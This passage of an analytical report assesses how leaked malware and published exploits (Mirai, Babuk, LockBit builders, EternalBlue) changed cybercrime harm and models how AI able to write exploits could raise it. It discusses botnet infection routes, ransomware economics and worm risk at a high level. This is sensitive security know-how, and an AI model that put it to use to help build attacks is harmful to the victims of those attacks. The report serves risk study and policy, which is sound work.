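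The November peak came from a new infection route. On 26 November, variants began to exploit a flaw in the system that internet providers use to manage customers' routers. One variant caused an outage at the German provider Deutsche Telekom when it crashed 900,000 of the company's routers while trying to infect them. The man responsible, Daniel Kaye, told a court that he had wanted the routers for his botnet and never meant to disable them. He also said that a Liberian internet provider had paid him $10,000 to attack its competitor, Lonestar.

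The direct effect of the release was mostly to add operators and variants. Between 30 September and 26 November, control of the infected devices spread from one group to many, but the number of devices did not jump lastingly. That number might have fallen without the release, given Anna-senpai's complaint that providers were cleaning up, but nobody can measure that. The release also contributed to Kaye's November attack, because he could attach his router exploit to a program that already worked. Otherwise, he would have had to write the rest himself or find another botnet to adapt.

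The increase in the total volume of DDoS attacks is also uncertain. About 24% of the devices that Level 3 confidently identified as Mirai bots had also taken part in Bashlite attacks. A camera that moves from another botnet to Mirai enlarges Mirai without adding to the number of attacking devices. None of these studies counted attacks by all botnets before and after the release, which is needed to estimate its marginal risk.

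### Why Mirai attracted operators when Zeus did not

Part of the contrast comes from how widely each program was used before its code became public. Many criminals already used Zeus, whereas one group controlled Mirai, so almost any use of Mirai by outsiders would appear as growth.

Unlike Zeus, Mirai came with its own means of spreading and a list of passwords that worked on hundreds of thousands of devices, so the published files covered far more of the work of building a botnet. Dale Drew, Level 3's security chief, told Threatpost that criminals could now start a botnet quickly from fully functional code, and that his company had seen them do it.

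Mirai's operators also had an easier way to get paid, because a DDoS operator sells the attack itself and needs no money mules. Bursztein concluded from the wide range of Mirai's victims that "booter" services, which attack any target a customer pays for, ran at least some of the largest clusters. Other operators wanted only to disrupt a rival's game server and didn't need to earn anything from the attack.

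### The shared pool of devices

Competition soon limited the new operators. They were all trying to infect the same poorly protected devices, and each version of Mirai removed competing malware from the devices it infected. The operators also attacked each other's infrastructure. Of the 484 control-server addresses in the 2017 study, 47 were targets of Mirai attacks. Although dozens of variants were active, Bursztein found that very few grew large enough to bring down a major website.

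In *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things*, Griffioen used 7,500 honeypots to record 300 million attempted infections by Mirai and its variants. The botnets did not spread fast enough on their own to replace the devices they lost, so they would have died out if operators had not kept pushing out new infections.

Internet providers helped reduce the number of infected devices. Deutsche Telekom repaired its routers soon after the November attack, and infections fell from their peak. Between September and February, the number of infected devices fell by 98.5% at Telefónica Colombia and by 90.2% at the Vietnamese provider VNPT. Because such drops were concentrated in particular networks, Antonakakis and colleagues inferred that some providers had taken action.

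Noroozian, Rodriguez and colleagues (2021), in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?*, tracked Mirai infections at 342 internet providers in 83 countries from 2016 to 2020. Infections peaked in late 2016, then fell to a low level that persisted. Closing off the connections Mirai used to spread did not significantly reduce a provider's infections. General malware cleanup seemed to work better. The quarter of providers that had done most to reduce other malware on household devices had Mirai infection rates 48% lower than the quarter that had done least. This is a correlation, and well-run providers may differ in other ways, but it fits the evidence from 2016 that what happened to the devices mattered more than who had the code.

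New flaws could still temporarily enlarge the pool of vulnerable devices. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (Famera, Hilger and colleagues, 2025) describes four later variants that combined the old code with exploits for newer weaknesses in popular devices. eWeek reported that one of them, Satori, used two router exploits to infect 700,000 devices in less than four days in December 2017. Researchers and the two largest affected providers worked together to stop it.

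### Aisuru, Kimwolf and their successors

Mirai's code is still in use ten years later. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Aisuru, a botnet that emerged in late 2024, is based on it. In 2025 a variant called Kimwolf reached devices inside home networks, which earlier botnets could not scan from outside. It used residential proxies, services that route customers' traffic through other people's home connections. Kimwolf eventually took over more than two million unofficial Android TV devices, which a source quoted by CyberScoop called an "untapped population."

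In November 2025 the combined botnet launched an attack that peaked at 31.4 terabits per second, according to The Hacker News (2026). It was about 50 times as large as the 2016 attack on Krebs, though it lasted only 35 seconds.

In a 2026 presentation, the equipment company Nokia estimated that conventional DDoS botnets peaked at about a million active devices between 2016 and 2024, and that 100 to 200 million devices were exploitable by the new route. Mirai's code was free throughout those years, so its availability can't explain why the limit rose. An AI model that could write something like Mirai would duplicate code that is already free, but one that helped an operator find another route into millions of untouched devices could add a great deal, even if the rest of the attack used old code.

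In March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany seized the infrastructure of the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices. Krebs on Security (2026) reported the US government's count of attack commands: over 200,000 from Aisuru, at least 90,000 from JackSkid, more than 25,000 from Kimwolf and about 1,000 from Mossad. If these commands include as many repeats as those of 2016 did, the number of separate attacks was much lower.

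What followed resembled the autumn of 2016. Nokia's *One year later* (2026) reports that Kimwolf broke up into more than 20 botnets competing for the same devices. A typical attack now came from 20,000 to 30,000 devices, down from hundreds of thousands, but attacks were at least as frequent. Over the year, the number of devices active each day in DDoS botnets, including those not descended from Mirai, rose from about one million to between eight and nine million. Nokia blames the growth of residential proxies largely on AI companies, which use the proxies to collect training data from websites that try to keep them out.

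Cloudflare (2026), which protects websites against such attacks, saw a similar pattern. It blocked 251 attacks above one terabit per second in the third quarter of 2026, down from 805 in the second. Yet its total for the quarter was 18.2 million attacks, roughly three times as many as a year earlier. Traffic that it classified as Mirai peaked in August at 57.23 petabytes, about 21% of all the network-level attack traffic it blocked that quarter. (Cloudflare gives the share as 46.5%, which doesn't match its own totals.)

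New variants have kept appearing. Poireault (2026), in *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies*, reported one in August that turns infected devices into proxies. Aisuru's control servers also seem to have returned. Only 9% of the known ones survived the March operation, but Censys found that within four months the number on a public list was more than double its level before the seizures. Volunteers compile that list, so some of the increase may be due to volunteers looking more closely.

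## Ransomware code and builders leaked since 2021

Ransomware encrypts the files on a victim's computers, and the attacker demands money to unlock them. In 2021 and 2022, the software behind three ransomware operations, Babuk, Conti and LockBit, became free to download. New groups then used it, as others had used Mirai, but nobody has shown that victims lost more money as a result.

### How ransomware gangs divide the work

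Most large operations follow a model called ransomware as a service. The developers write the ransomware and run a website where they publish stolen data. They may also negotiate with victims and launder the money. Affiliates break into companies' networks and install the ransomware. Some affiliates buy stolen logins from criminals known as initial access brokers. Murray and colleagues put the developers' share of a ransom at about 20%. LockBit, the most active of these services in 2022, had about 190 affiliates before police disrupted it in February 2024.

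An affiliate can therefore attack a company without knowing how to write ransomware. Leaked software is most useful to people no ransomware service would accept, and to affiliates who want to keep the 20% of each ransom that the service takes. An affiliate who leaves for that reason adds a new name to the list of ransomware groups, but the number of attacks may stay the same.

The leaks came in two forms: source code, which a programmer has to edit and compile into a working file, and builders, which do this automatically. According to Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, builders usually have menus for choosing features and settings, and they produce finished ransomware without showing the source code or requiring a compiler. A novice can use a builder at once but can't add anything that its menus don't offer.

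### Babuk

The builder for Babuk ransomware appeared online in June 2021, according to The Record's *A ransomware source code leak spawned at least 10 ‘Babuk’ imitators*. That September, an alleged member of the gang posted the source code on a Russian-language forum. Tech Newsday's *Babuk Ransomware Full Source Code Leaked on Hacker Forum* (2021) reported that the files included versions for Windows, network storage devices and VMware ESXi.

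ESXi is a hypervisor, a program that runs many virtual computers on one physical server. An attacker who encrypts one such server can disable many of a company's systems at once. SentinelLABS's *Hypervisor Ransomware* identified ten ransomware families that emerged between mid-2022 and mid-2023 and attacked ESXi with programs based on the Babuk code.

Criminals were slow to use the leaked code. A SentinelLABS text reprinted in Global Security Mag's *Hypervisor ransomware* describes few signs of reuse through early 2022, apart from a short-lived "Babuk 2.0" and occasional new Windows ransomware. Someone assessing the leak after six months would have concluded that it had little effect. By contrast, new operators appeared within days of the Mirai leak.

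Some of the users were experienced criminals. Dark Reading's *Multiple Ransomware Groups Adapt Babuk Code to Target ESXi VMs* links a few of the ten families to major groups such as Conti. The code probably let them attack a new kind of target, since SentinelLABS notes that it helped attackers who lacked the expertise to write a working program for Linux systems. Other users seem to have been new. In April 2023 Cisco Talos discovered RA Group, which used Babuk code against manufacturers, insurers, wealth managers and drug companies in five countries.

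No total exists for the victims of these families or for the ransoms those victims paid. Trend Micro's *New Linux-Based Ransomware Cheerscrypt Targeting ESXi Devices* says only that Cheerscrypt, one of the early families, appeared in "multiple attacks".

The leak also allowed researchers to release a free decryption tool about two months later, according to SecurityWeek's *Leaked Babuk Code Fuels New Wave of VMware ESXi Ransomware*. The tool probably did little for victims of later copies of the ransomware, because those attackers would have used their own keys.

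### Conti and LockBit 3.0

Conti's source code leaked in early 2022, after the group publicly supported Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Cisco Talos lists it among the leaks that made ransomware easier for unskilled criminals, but does not say how many groups used it.

On 21 September 2022, somebody published the builder for LockBit 3.0, then the newest version of the LockBit gang's ransomware. RH-ISAC's *LockBit 3.0 Builder Code Leak Technical Analysis* and Trend Micro attribute the leak to a developer who worked with the gang, whereas Cisco Talos describes it as a protest by affiliates.

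The security firm Kaspersky examined 396 samples of LockBit 3.0 and published the results on its research site, Securelist, in 2023. Security Affairs' *Leaked LockBit 3.0 ransomware builder used by multiple threat actors* reports that the leaked builder had produced 312 of them, or 79%. Many kept the builder's default settings or changed little, which suggested to the researchers that the attackers were in a hurry or lazy.

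LockBit's own affiliates could have used the same builder, so outsiders may have made fewer than 79% of the samples. The ransom notes are a better clue. SC Media reported that 77 of the 396 samples had notes that never mentioned LockBit, which would be strange for a gang that relies on its name. The number of samples made by outsiders is probably higher than 77, since an outsider could also keep the LockBit name to frighten victims.

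The outsiders included the groups Bl00dy, Buhti and GetLucky. SC Media reported that another group, the previously unknown National Hazard Agency, demanded $3 million from one victim. Infosecurity Magazine reported that attacks with customised versions of LockBit increased after the leak, but gave no figure.

### Small demands and falling payments

Most newcomers seem to have asked for much less than the $3 million that National Hazard Agency demanded from one victim. Cisco Talos found demands of between $3.50 and $4,390 from several groups that used leaked code or builders, while the best-known gangs typically demanded millions. Talos suggests that the people making these small demands may be working alone, testing their ransomware or new to the business.

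Several groups used Yashma, a renamed version of the Chaos builder that leaked in April 2022. One demanded its ransom in Kuwaiti dinars. Another, apparently Vietnamese, attacked victims in Bulgaria, China and Vietnam. The free builders seem to have brought in people and places that the large gangs had not, though their low ransoms limit the damage per victim.

Murray and colleagues cite a count of all active ransomware groups that rose from 68 in 2023 to 95 in 2024. They also cite the cryptocurrency analysts Chainalysis, who put total ransom payments at $813 million in 2024, about 36% less than the year before. Neither figure isolates the effect of the leaks. Police action against LockBit may have scattered its affiliates among new groups, and victims had become less willing to pay. But the figures show that the number of groups can grow by 40% while ransom payments fall.

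Payments are an incomplete measure of harm, because a company that refuses to pay still has to rebuild its systems. The published counts of ransomware built from leaked code date from 2023, so they can't show how many attacks in 2025 or 2026 relied on that code.

### Why counts of variants run high

Ransomware groups often rename themselves or merge, and one affiliate may work for several services at once. A count of names can therefore rise while the same people carry out the same attacks. The Yashma builder, for example, was Chaos under a new name.

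The programs themselves may hardly differ. Tamas Boczan, a threat analyst at the security firm VMRay, has tracked versions of Ursnif, a malware family whose source code has been on GitHub since 2015. He describes the difficulty of telling apart dozens or hundreds of variants with almost identical code. Often only the settings or the attacker's server have changed, and Boczan found that the settings were the best way to sort the samples into groups. A builder can make new files in moments, so counting every distinct file gives a much larger number than counting groups sorted by settings.

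Detection also improves after a leak, because defenders can use the source code to write rules that recognise malware derived from it. Cisco Talos expects this to help defenders block new variants early. Defenders will also find variants they would previously have missed or filed under another name. However, attackers can use leaked code to make investigators blame somebody else.

### Measuring how much malware is copied

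Researchers have tried to measure variety directly by comparing source code. An early collection, MalSource, contains 456 samples, some dating back to 1975. *Exploring the connection between coding habits and cognitive styles in malware developers* (Vouvoutsis, Patsakis and Casino, 2026) reports that MalSource's creators found extensive copying within and between malware families. The 2026 paper uses its own set of 658 leaked projects.

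A much larger comparison comes from Tereszkowski-Kaminski, Dash and Suarez-Tangil, in *A Study of Malicious Source Code Reuse*. They gathered more than 12 million functions, the small units from which programs are built, from GitHub, criminal forums and the programmers' help site Stack Overflow. They then looked for clones, which researchers sort into four types:

- Type 1 clones are identical except for spacing, layout and comments.
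- Type 2 clones may also have different names and fixed values.
- Type 3 clones have added, removed or altered statements as well.
- Type 4 clones do the same job in a different way, as two sorting methods do.

The study covers the first three types, so it can detect reused code when a criminal renames everything and edits a few lines, but not when the criminal rewrites a function from scratch. An AI model can easily do such a rewrite, which would make old malware look new by this measure.

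The researchers found 4,138 C and C++ projects and forum threads that shared at least one function with another project or thread. These formed 152 clusters, and one cluster contained 90% of the projects. Seven ransomware projects formed their own cluster, sharing functions for encrypting files and listing folders. One of the seven was a collection of other people's ransomware.

Counting each project as a kind of malware would give 4,138 kinds, and counting each cluster would give 152. The cluster count is too low, because a single copied function can put two otherwise different programs in the same cluster, and because projects that share no code are left out. The true number is between the two and depends on how much two programs must differ to count as distinct.

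Tereszkowski-Kaminski and colleagues tested their method for separating malicious code from harmless code on 100 repositories of each kind. It kept 27 malicious repositories and two harmless ones, which gives a precision of 93.1%, but it discarded nearly three-quarters of the malicious ones. They did not use dates, so they can't tell who copied from whom. The posted code was also not necessarily used in any attack, and one of the Linux projects appeared to be homework.

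### SaferAI's model of one kind of ransomware attack

Murray and colleagues approached the question by looking at harm. In the ransomware scenario their human experts assessed, gangs of about ten affiliates attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. The gang gets in through a flaw in internet-facing software, steals data and then encrypts the company's files.

The first estimate, of the harm without AI, started from about 700 affiliates worldwide and assumed that 200 were gangs of this size. It counted only the 40% of those gangs that attack such companies, then the 40% of those that both steal and encrypt data, then the 29% of those that get in through a software flaw. That left about nine gangs, rounded to ten.

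The number of attempts was harder to estimate. It came to 150 a year based on the gang's working hours, 350 based on known successes, and 400 based on the income needed to keep a gang together. They settled on 200. A successful attack requires nine steps, each with an estimated 50% to 90% chance of success, and multiplying these chances gives 6.4%. Each successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million: $650,000 for recovery and an average ransom of $165,000, assuming 30% of victims pay.

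10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

One risk model sets the chance that a gang could obtain its malware and tools at 100%. Ransomware was already available from ransomware services, so the model adds no risk for AI's ability to write it.

To estimate the effect of AI, they asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular problems from two hacking benchmarks. The table gives the answers of five experts simulated by a language model. Each cell shows the most likely value, with the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets.

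| Factor | No AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Chance of getting into the network | 60% (25–90%) | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.65m ($0.3m–$1.5m) | $0.70m ($0.28m–$1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m–$1.53m) |

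No single factor changes much for the AI of 2025, but multiplying the most likely values of all the factors, as in the baseline, gives about $260 million of harm a year, two and a half times the baseline. For the stronger AI, the harm is about $590 million a year.

The model's own totals come from a simulation, which gives a most likely harm of $103 million with the AI of 2025, almost the same as the baseline, and $196 million with the stronger AI. These totals can't be compared directly with the $102 million, because the simulation draws from the whole range of each factor and its results are very lopsided. The range for the AI of 2025 runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion. Given this uncertainty, the model supports the claim that AI probably adds harm here, but not an estimate of how much.

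The nine human experts expected far larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Both groups were judging attackers with unrestricted access to AI, and the model leaves out any improvement in defences. Either choice could lead to an overestimate of the added harm.

For ransomware attacks on large companies, the simulated experts estimated slightly less harm with 2025 AI than without it. They argued that the tools could mislead a skilled gang and slow it down. Part of the reduction was an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the most expensive outcomes from the average.

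### Technical skill or a place in an affiliate programme

The human experts disagreed about whether AI would bring in new gangs. Some said the hardest part of becoming an affiliate is getting a ransomware service to accept the application, which is not a technical problem. LockBit, for example, had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. If they are right, better technical help will not change the number of gangs much, just as free copies of Zeus did not supply criminals with money mules.

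Others replied that newcomers could use old leaked ransomware instead of a service, especially in countries where the police are weak. The objection was that a victim has to believe the gang will publish the stolen data if it isn't paid and unlock the files if it is, which is easier to believe of a gang with an established name and a well-known leak site. A third group thought that growth might come from existing gangs switching to this type of attack, which would increase attacks in this scenario but reduce them in another.

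The leaks are a partial test of these views. They let anyone get working ransomware without submitting an application or paying a deposit, and newcomers did appear. But many of them demanded a few thousand dollars or less, as one would expect if reputation was still scarce. The low demands aren't proof of this, because some newcomers were attacking individuals and small firms that could never have paid more. National Hazard Agency had no established reputation and still demanded millions, though nobody has reported whether it was paid.

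The simulated experts divided along the same lines. At low levels of AI capability, they agreed that few new gangs would form, since AI would not supply the money, contacts and organisation that a gang needs. They disagreed more as the AI became more capable. Some expected a model that could solve the hardest problems to help only gangs that were just short of the necessary skill, while others thought it would fundamentally change who could attempt an attack.

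## Exploits made public, from disclosure statistics to EternalBlue

Publishing a vulnerability, a software flaw that an attacker can use, gives away much less than leaking a malware kit such as Zeus. Someone who reads a description of the flaw still has to write an exploit for it, add malware to run once inside, find computers with the flaw and make money from them. A published exploit removes only the first of these steps.

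Publishing an exploit also helps defenders in a way that leaking a kit does not. Once the software's maker knows about the flaw, it can release an update, called a patch, that removes the flaw and stops the exploit from working on every computer where the patch is installed. No single update could stop Zeus, because its buyers could infect computers in any way they liked. So the harm from a published exploit depends on whether attackers use it faster than people install the patch.

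### Zero-day attacks before and after disclosure

A zero-day attack uses a vulnerability that is not yet public. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched for such attacks in the security firm Symantec's records of 300 million files downloaded to 11 million computers. They started from known vulnerabilities in Windows software, identified malicious files that exploited them, and looked up when each file first appeared. A file that appeared before the vulnerability it exploited became public was evidence of a zero-day attack.

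They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. Attackers had used them for 312 days on average before disclosure. In 15 of the 18 cases, they had targeted fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000. The number of malware variants rose by a factor of 183 to 85,000, although elsewhere the paper gives these figures as additional variants per day.

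Bilge and Dumitras used different measures for attacks before and after disclosure. For the earlier period, they counted downloads of files that Symantec later recognised as malicious, and for the later period, they counted detections by Symantec's antivirus software. Their method could also miss malware that changes its file with every copy, which was the main reason it missed 24 zero-day flaws that Symantec's analysts knew about. The true number of attacks before disclosure was therefore probably higher, and the increase afterwards smaller.

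Attackers also have a reason to use a secret exploit sparingly. Dark Reading's *Zero-Day Attacks Long-Lived, Presage Mass Exploitation* explains that a large attack might alert antivirus companies to it. Once the flaw is public, its original users have less reason to hold back, so some of the increase may come from them rather than new attackers. But Bilge and Dumitras think the growth in variants came mainly from other malware adopting exploits that had already worked, since repackaging the same files could hardly explain so large a rise.

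A real increase in attacks on one flaw may not mean more attacks overall, because attackers may have switched from an older exploit. *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, by Allodi, Massacci and Williams, cites a 2015 study by Mitra and Ransbotham that found no effect of early disclosure on the number of recorded attacks. The disclosure figures are good evidence that attackers pay attention to what becomes public, but they don't reliably show how much harm publication adds.

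### Four years of honeypots and Metasploit

Metasploit is a free toolkit with a large collection of working exploits that a user can run with a short command. Each release added new exploits, so the release dates can be used to test whether attacks follow publication. *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks* (Ramirez-Silva and Dacier, 2007) used nearly four years of records from a network of honeypots that had grown to about 50 installations in 30 countries.

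The researchers ran Metasploit's exploits against their own honeypot to learn what traces each one left, then searched the network's records for similar traces. Of about 150,000 groups of similar attacks, 19,000 matched. Many of these probably came from other tools that contact computers in the same way, so the researchers kept only the groups that were most active around the date the matching exploit was added to Metasploit, which left about 700.

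Attacks in these groups peaked the day after the release and lasted only a day or two. Some exploits were in use slightly before their official release. Only a few hundred machines were attacking at the peak, but each installation monitored just three internet addresses.

Ramirez-Silva and Dacier had expected novices to hear about a new exploit gradually, so that attacks would build up and fade over days or weeks. The attacks instead came in short bursts, and they inferred that the attackers were organised people who watched for new exploits and immediately tried them on a large scale.

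Their filter partly produced this pattern. It discarded any group whose busiest day fell more than five days from a release, and a slow build-up among novices could easily have peaked later than that. A looser search without this rule also found a burst, but added only 80 groups. The honeypots would also have missed a novice who attacked one chosen website, because they recorded only attackers who happened to contact their addresses. The study is convincing evidence that some attackers moved quickly, but it doesn't rule out slower use by others.

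### Exploit code before and after the patch

More recent work covers many more vulnerabilities. The first volume of *Prioritization to Prediction*, a series by the Cyentia Institute, a data science firm, reported that attackers were seven times as likely to exploit a vulnerability if exploit code for it existed. Detected attacks rose fivefold when the code came out.

The Cyentia Institute's seventh volume examined 59,695 vulnerabilities published between 2017 and 2020. Exploit code existed for 6.5% of them, attackers exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. Attackers therefore exploited 20% of the vulnerabilities with exploit code and about 2.6% of those without it. But a flaw in popular software attracts both researchers who publish code and criminals who would have written their own, so publication can't account for the whole difference.

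Timing gives a somewhat better comparison. When exploit code came out before the patch, exploitation ran an average of 98 days earlier than when the patch came first. The analysts then tested two ways in which early code might help defenders:

- It might persuade organisations to fix the flaw sooner. In fact, they took an average of 63 days when the code came first and 53 days when the patch did.
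- It might help security companies recognise attacks sooner, which would make exploitation appear to start earlier. But the companies produced their detection rules more slowly when the code came first.

The analysts concluded that publishing exploits before patches harms defenders, and said they had ruled out all other explanations. But neither test addresses the possibility that some code became public early because attackers were already using the flaw. Kenna Security, which sells software for deciding which flaws to fix first, commissioned the research and supplied much of the data.

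Supporters of full disclosure, the policy of publishing flaws even before a patch exists, say that publicity forces software makers to act. Cyentia's test measured how fast organisations fixed their computers, not how fast makers wrote patches, so it doesn't settle this. Bilge and Dumitras report that makers prioritise flaws that are public or about to become so. Disclosure can also end secret attacks, which in their study had gone on for an average of ten months before disclosure.

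Another argument for publication is that somebody else will find the flaw anyway. Darren Meyer of the security firm Veracode made this point in Dark Reading's *Attackers Crib Exploit Code, But Net Benefit For Defenders* (2013), saying that silence would only give an attacker more time. Estimates of how often others find the same flaw vary, but one study, reported in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, found that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stockpile of zero-day vulnerabilities within a year. Even if the true rate were three times as high, publishing a flaw would usually inform attackers who would not have found it that year.

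Researchers can keep most of the benefits of publishing an exploit if they tell the software's maker first and publish once a patch is ready. The sixth volume of Cyentia's series found that defenders took about a month after a patch came out to fix half of their vulnerable systems, while exploitation took two and a half months to reach half of its eventual spread.

Some attackers now move much faster than that average. *From exclusive to widespread* (Zettl-Schabath and Roy, 2026) describes a flaw in the file-compression program WinRAR that criminals had exploited secretly for months before it became public in August 2023. Several state-backed groups began exploiting it within hours of the disclosure and the release of demonstration code. In January 2026 the Russian group APT28 started using a flaw in Microsoft Office less than 24 hours after it was disclosed. These are selected cases, so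 they don't show an average speed, but attacks this fast leave defenders little time to install a patch, even when one is ready on the day of disclosure.

### Why attackers keep using old exploits

Most criminals need new exploits less urgently. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits examined 18 exploits from the 20 leading "crime packs", kits for infecting people's computers. According to Dark Reading, he traced the crucial code in all 18 to a security researcher, a security company's blog or a sophisticated espionage campaign. HD Moore, then at the security firm Rapid7, said there was "no economic reason" for the packs' developers to write their own.

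Allodi and colleagues turned this reasoning into a model of the "work-averse" attacker. An attacker who already has a working exploit can keep using it on everybody who has not installed the patch. In simplified form, writing another pays only if

income per computer × additional computers reached > cost of the new exploit

As more people install the patch, the old exploit works on fewer computers, until writing a new one is worth the effort. The model predicts that attackers will prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, rarely write two exploits for the same version of a program, and replace their exploits slowly.

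The researchers tested this on the same Symantec collection that Bilge and Dumitras used. They compiled 2.57 million records, each describing two successive attacks on computers with similar characteristics. The later attack was more likely to use the same vulnerability than a different one unless more than two years separated them. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still relied on the same exploit.

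Attackers did sometimes exploit two flaws in the same version of a program. The clearest case was Internet Explorer 7, but the published code for the second exploit was essentially a rearrangement of the first, so it took almost no effort to write. This supports the idea that the effort of writing a new exploit holds attackers back.

Antivirus software recognises familiar exploits more easily than new ones, which would exaggerate reuse in the data. The data also reflect the habits of Symantec's customers, and the regression explained only about 10% of the variation in how many computers were attacked. The slow turnover describes mass attacks, so it doesn't conflict with the speed of APT28, which targeted particular European governments.

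By this calculation, attackers might replace their exploits sooner if an AI model made new ones easier to write. The model could also turn public descriptions of flaws into usable exploits. Nearly 56,000 of the vulnerabilities in Cyentia's seventh volume had no known exploit code. A model that can write the missing exploits could add a great deal of risk, even though those flaws are already public.

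### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

Few attackers could have written EternalBlue, the exploit whose release did the most damage. It took control of Windows computers without any action by their users. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed it by 2012 and used it for intelligence work for at least five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then stole it along with other NSA tools.

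Halstead and Righetti (2026) trace the release and use of EternalBlue in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. The NSA warned Microsoft in early 2017, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March. About 400 million computers were vulnerable before the patch. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later, on 14 April, when many users still had not installed the patch. Within the next eleven weeks, two worms, programs that spread between computers by themselves, used the exploit.

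| | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | 12 May 2017 | 27 June 2017 |
| Attacker | North Korea | Russia |
| Apparent aim | To raise money | To damage Ukraine |
| Computers infected | About 230,000 | About 670,000 |
| Estimated damage | About $1 billion | About $10 billion |

Halstead and Righetti estimated the damage figures themselves. They distrust many of the published figures for earlier worms, which often come from consultancies and company blogs that don't explain their methods.

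Both attacks could have been much worse. After seven hours, a security researcher found an accidental "kill switch" in WannaCry that stopped it from encrypting files on new computers. NotPetya entered companies through Ukrainian accounting software and spread only inside their networks. It still reached foreign firms, including Russian ones, that had Ukrainian subsidiaries. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions could have caused around $100 billion in damage.

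Organisations that had installed the patch on most of their computers were still not fully protected. Once inside a network, NotPetya could also steal passwords with a freely available tool and use them to enter patched machines.

WannaCry is the stronger evidence that the leak added harm. Researchers had found an early version in February 2017 that had no way of spreading, and EternalBlue supplied one. The evidence from NotPetya is less certain, because Russia's hackers had started work on it in December 2016 and may have had the stolen exploits by February, in which case they didn't need the public leak.

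### The GovAI worm model

Halstead and Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) use these attacks to estimate what would happen if AI made such exploits common. They call an exploit "elite" if it needs no action by the victim, gives the attacker a high level of control and works on more than 10 million systems. They think developing one is harder than all the other work on a data-damaging worm combined.

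Their argument requires many people who would release a worm if they could. Of the 17 major worms from 1998 to 2023 in a dataset they examined, 13 appeared before 2005, and individual hackers probably launched at least eight of those. Email filters and better patching then made worms harder to write. The only two after 2008, WannaCry and NotPetya, both used leaked elite exploits.

The model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, it multiplies the chance that its members can build a worm by the chance that at least one of them would be willing to release it. It then combines the results to get the chance of at least one attack in a year.

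expected damage = (1 − chance that no class attacks) × damage per attack

A hypothetical example with two classes of attacker shows why the exploit matters so much. Suppose states can certainly build a worm but have only a 4% chance of wanting to release one in a given year. At least one hacker certainly wants to release a worm, but there is only a 1% chance that hackers can build one. The chance of an attack is then 1 − 0.96 × 0.99, or about 5%. At $10 billion per attack, the expected damage is about $0.5 billion a year. If AI raises the chance that hackers can build a worm to 20%, the chance of an attack rises to about 23% and the expected damage to $2.3 billion a year. The marginal risk is about $1.8 billion a year, all of it from hackers who were previously willing but unable to attack.

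To get estimates for the real model, Halstead and Righetti ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people and paid participants an average of about $700. Eight cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) answered in July and August 2025. Thirteen superforecasters but only four experts took part in a further round in December 2025 and January 2026. Respondents read a 16-page summary of the research that left out the researchers' own estimates.

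The survey compared a baseline with no further improvement in AI to a scenario in which AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled individual hackers to develop elite exploits within three months of full-time work. By default, respondents were to assume open-weight models without safeguards. The results were:

- **Risk model:** the expected damage from the first major worm attack rises by roughly $1–10 billion a year.
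- **Direct estimates:** the median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly triples, and the median expected damage from all worms rises two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

These estimates are accurate to an order of magnitude at best. The experts were people the researchers could easily reach, some of whom had commented on earlier drafts. The researchers supplied the model's damage figures themselves, and respondents disagreed widely about the abilities of mid-level attackers and the willingness of states. The model's formula also leaves out defenders' use of the same AI to find and patch flaws first. In response to a separate question, the median respondent said giving vetted defenders a four-month head start would reduce the risk, though some doubted four months would be enough.

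The leak of EternalBlue also complicates the claim that elite exploits are the main bottleneck. Anyone could download the exploit from April 2017 onward, yet both major worms that used it came from states. Individual hackers may have lacked something else they needed, or so many people may have installed the patch in response to WannaCry that later attackers had few targets left. Reviewers of the GovAI report pointed out that attackers might also avoid the bottleneck, for example by combining several weaker exploits in one worm.

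The survey predates Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is much better at writing exploits than the models available when respondents answered. The median expert expected AI to reach the survey's threshold in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both forecasts conservative. When they wrote, they did not think the threshold had been met, because nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards. However, they could not rule out that an open-weight model of the same ability would meet it.

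## AI tools among cybercriminals who already have ready-made ones

Few cybercriminals need an exploit as rare as EternalBlue. Most use scripts, kits and services made by other people, many of them free. AI adds to the harm they do only if it does something these tools don't, such as adapting a script that fails against a particular target. Researchers have looked for evidence of this extra help in forum conversations, an AI company's records and logs that attackers left behind, and their conclusions differ.

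### Three years of forum conversations

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied what members of cybercrime forums wrote about AI. The title refers to two possible futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", one person could use AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) to run a whole criminal business. In "Vibercrime", chatbots make coding easier, but the business of cybercrime stays much the same.

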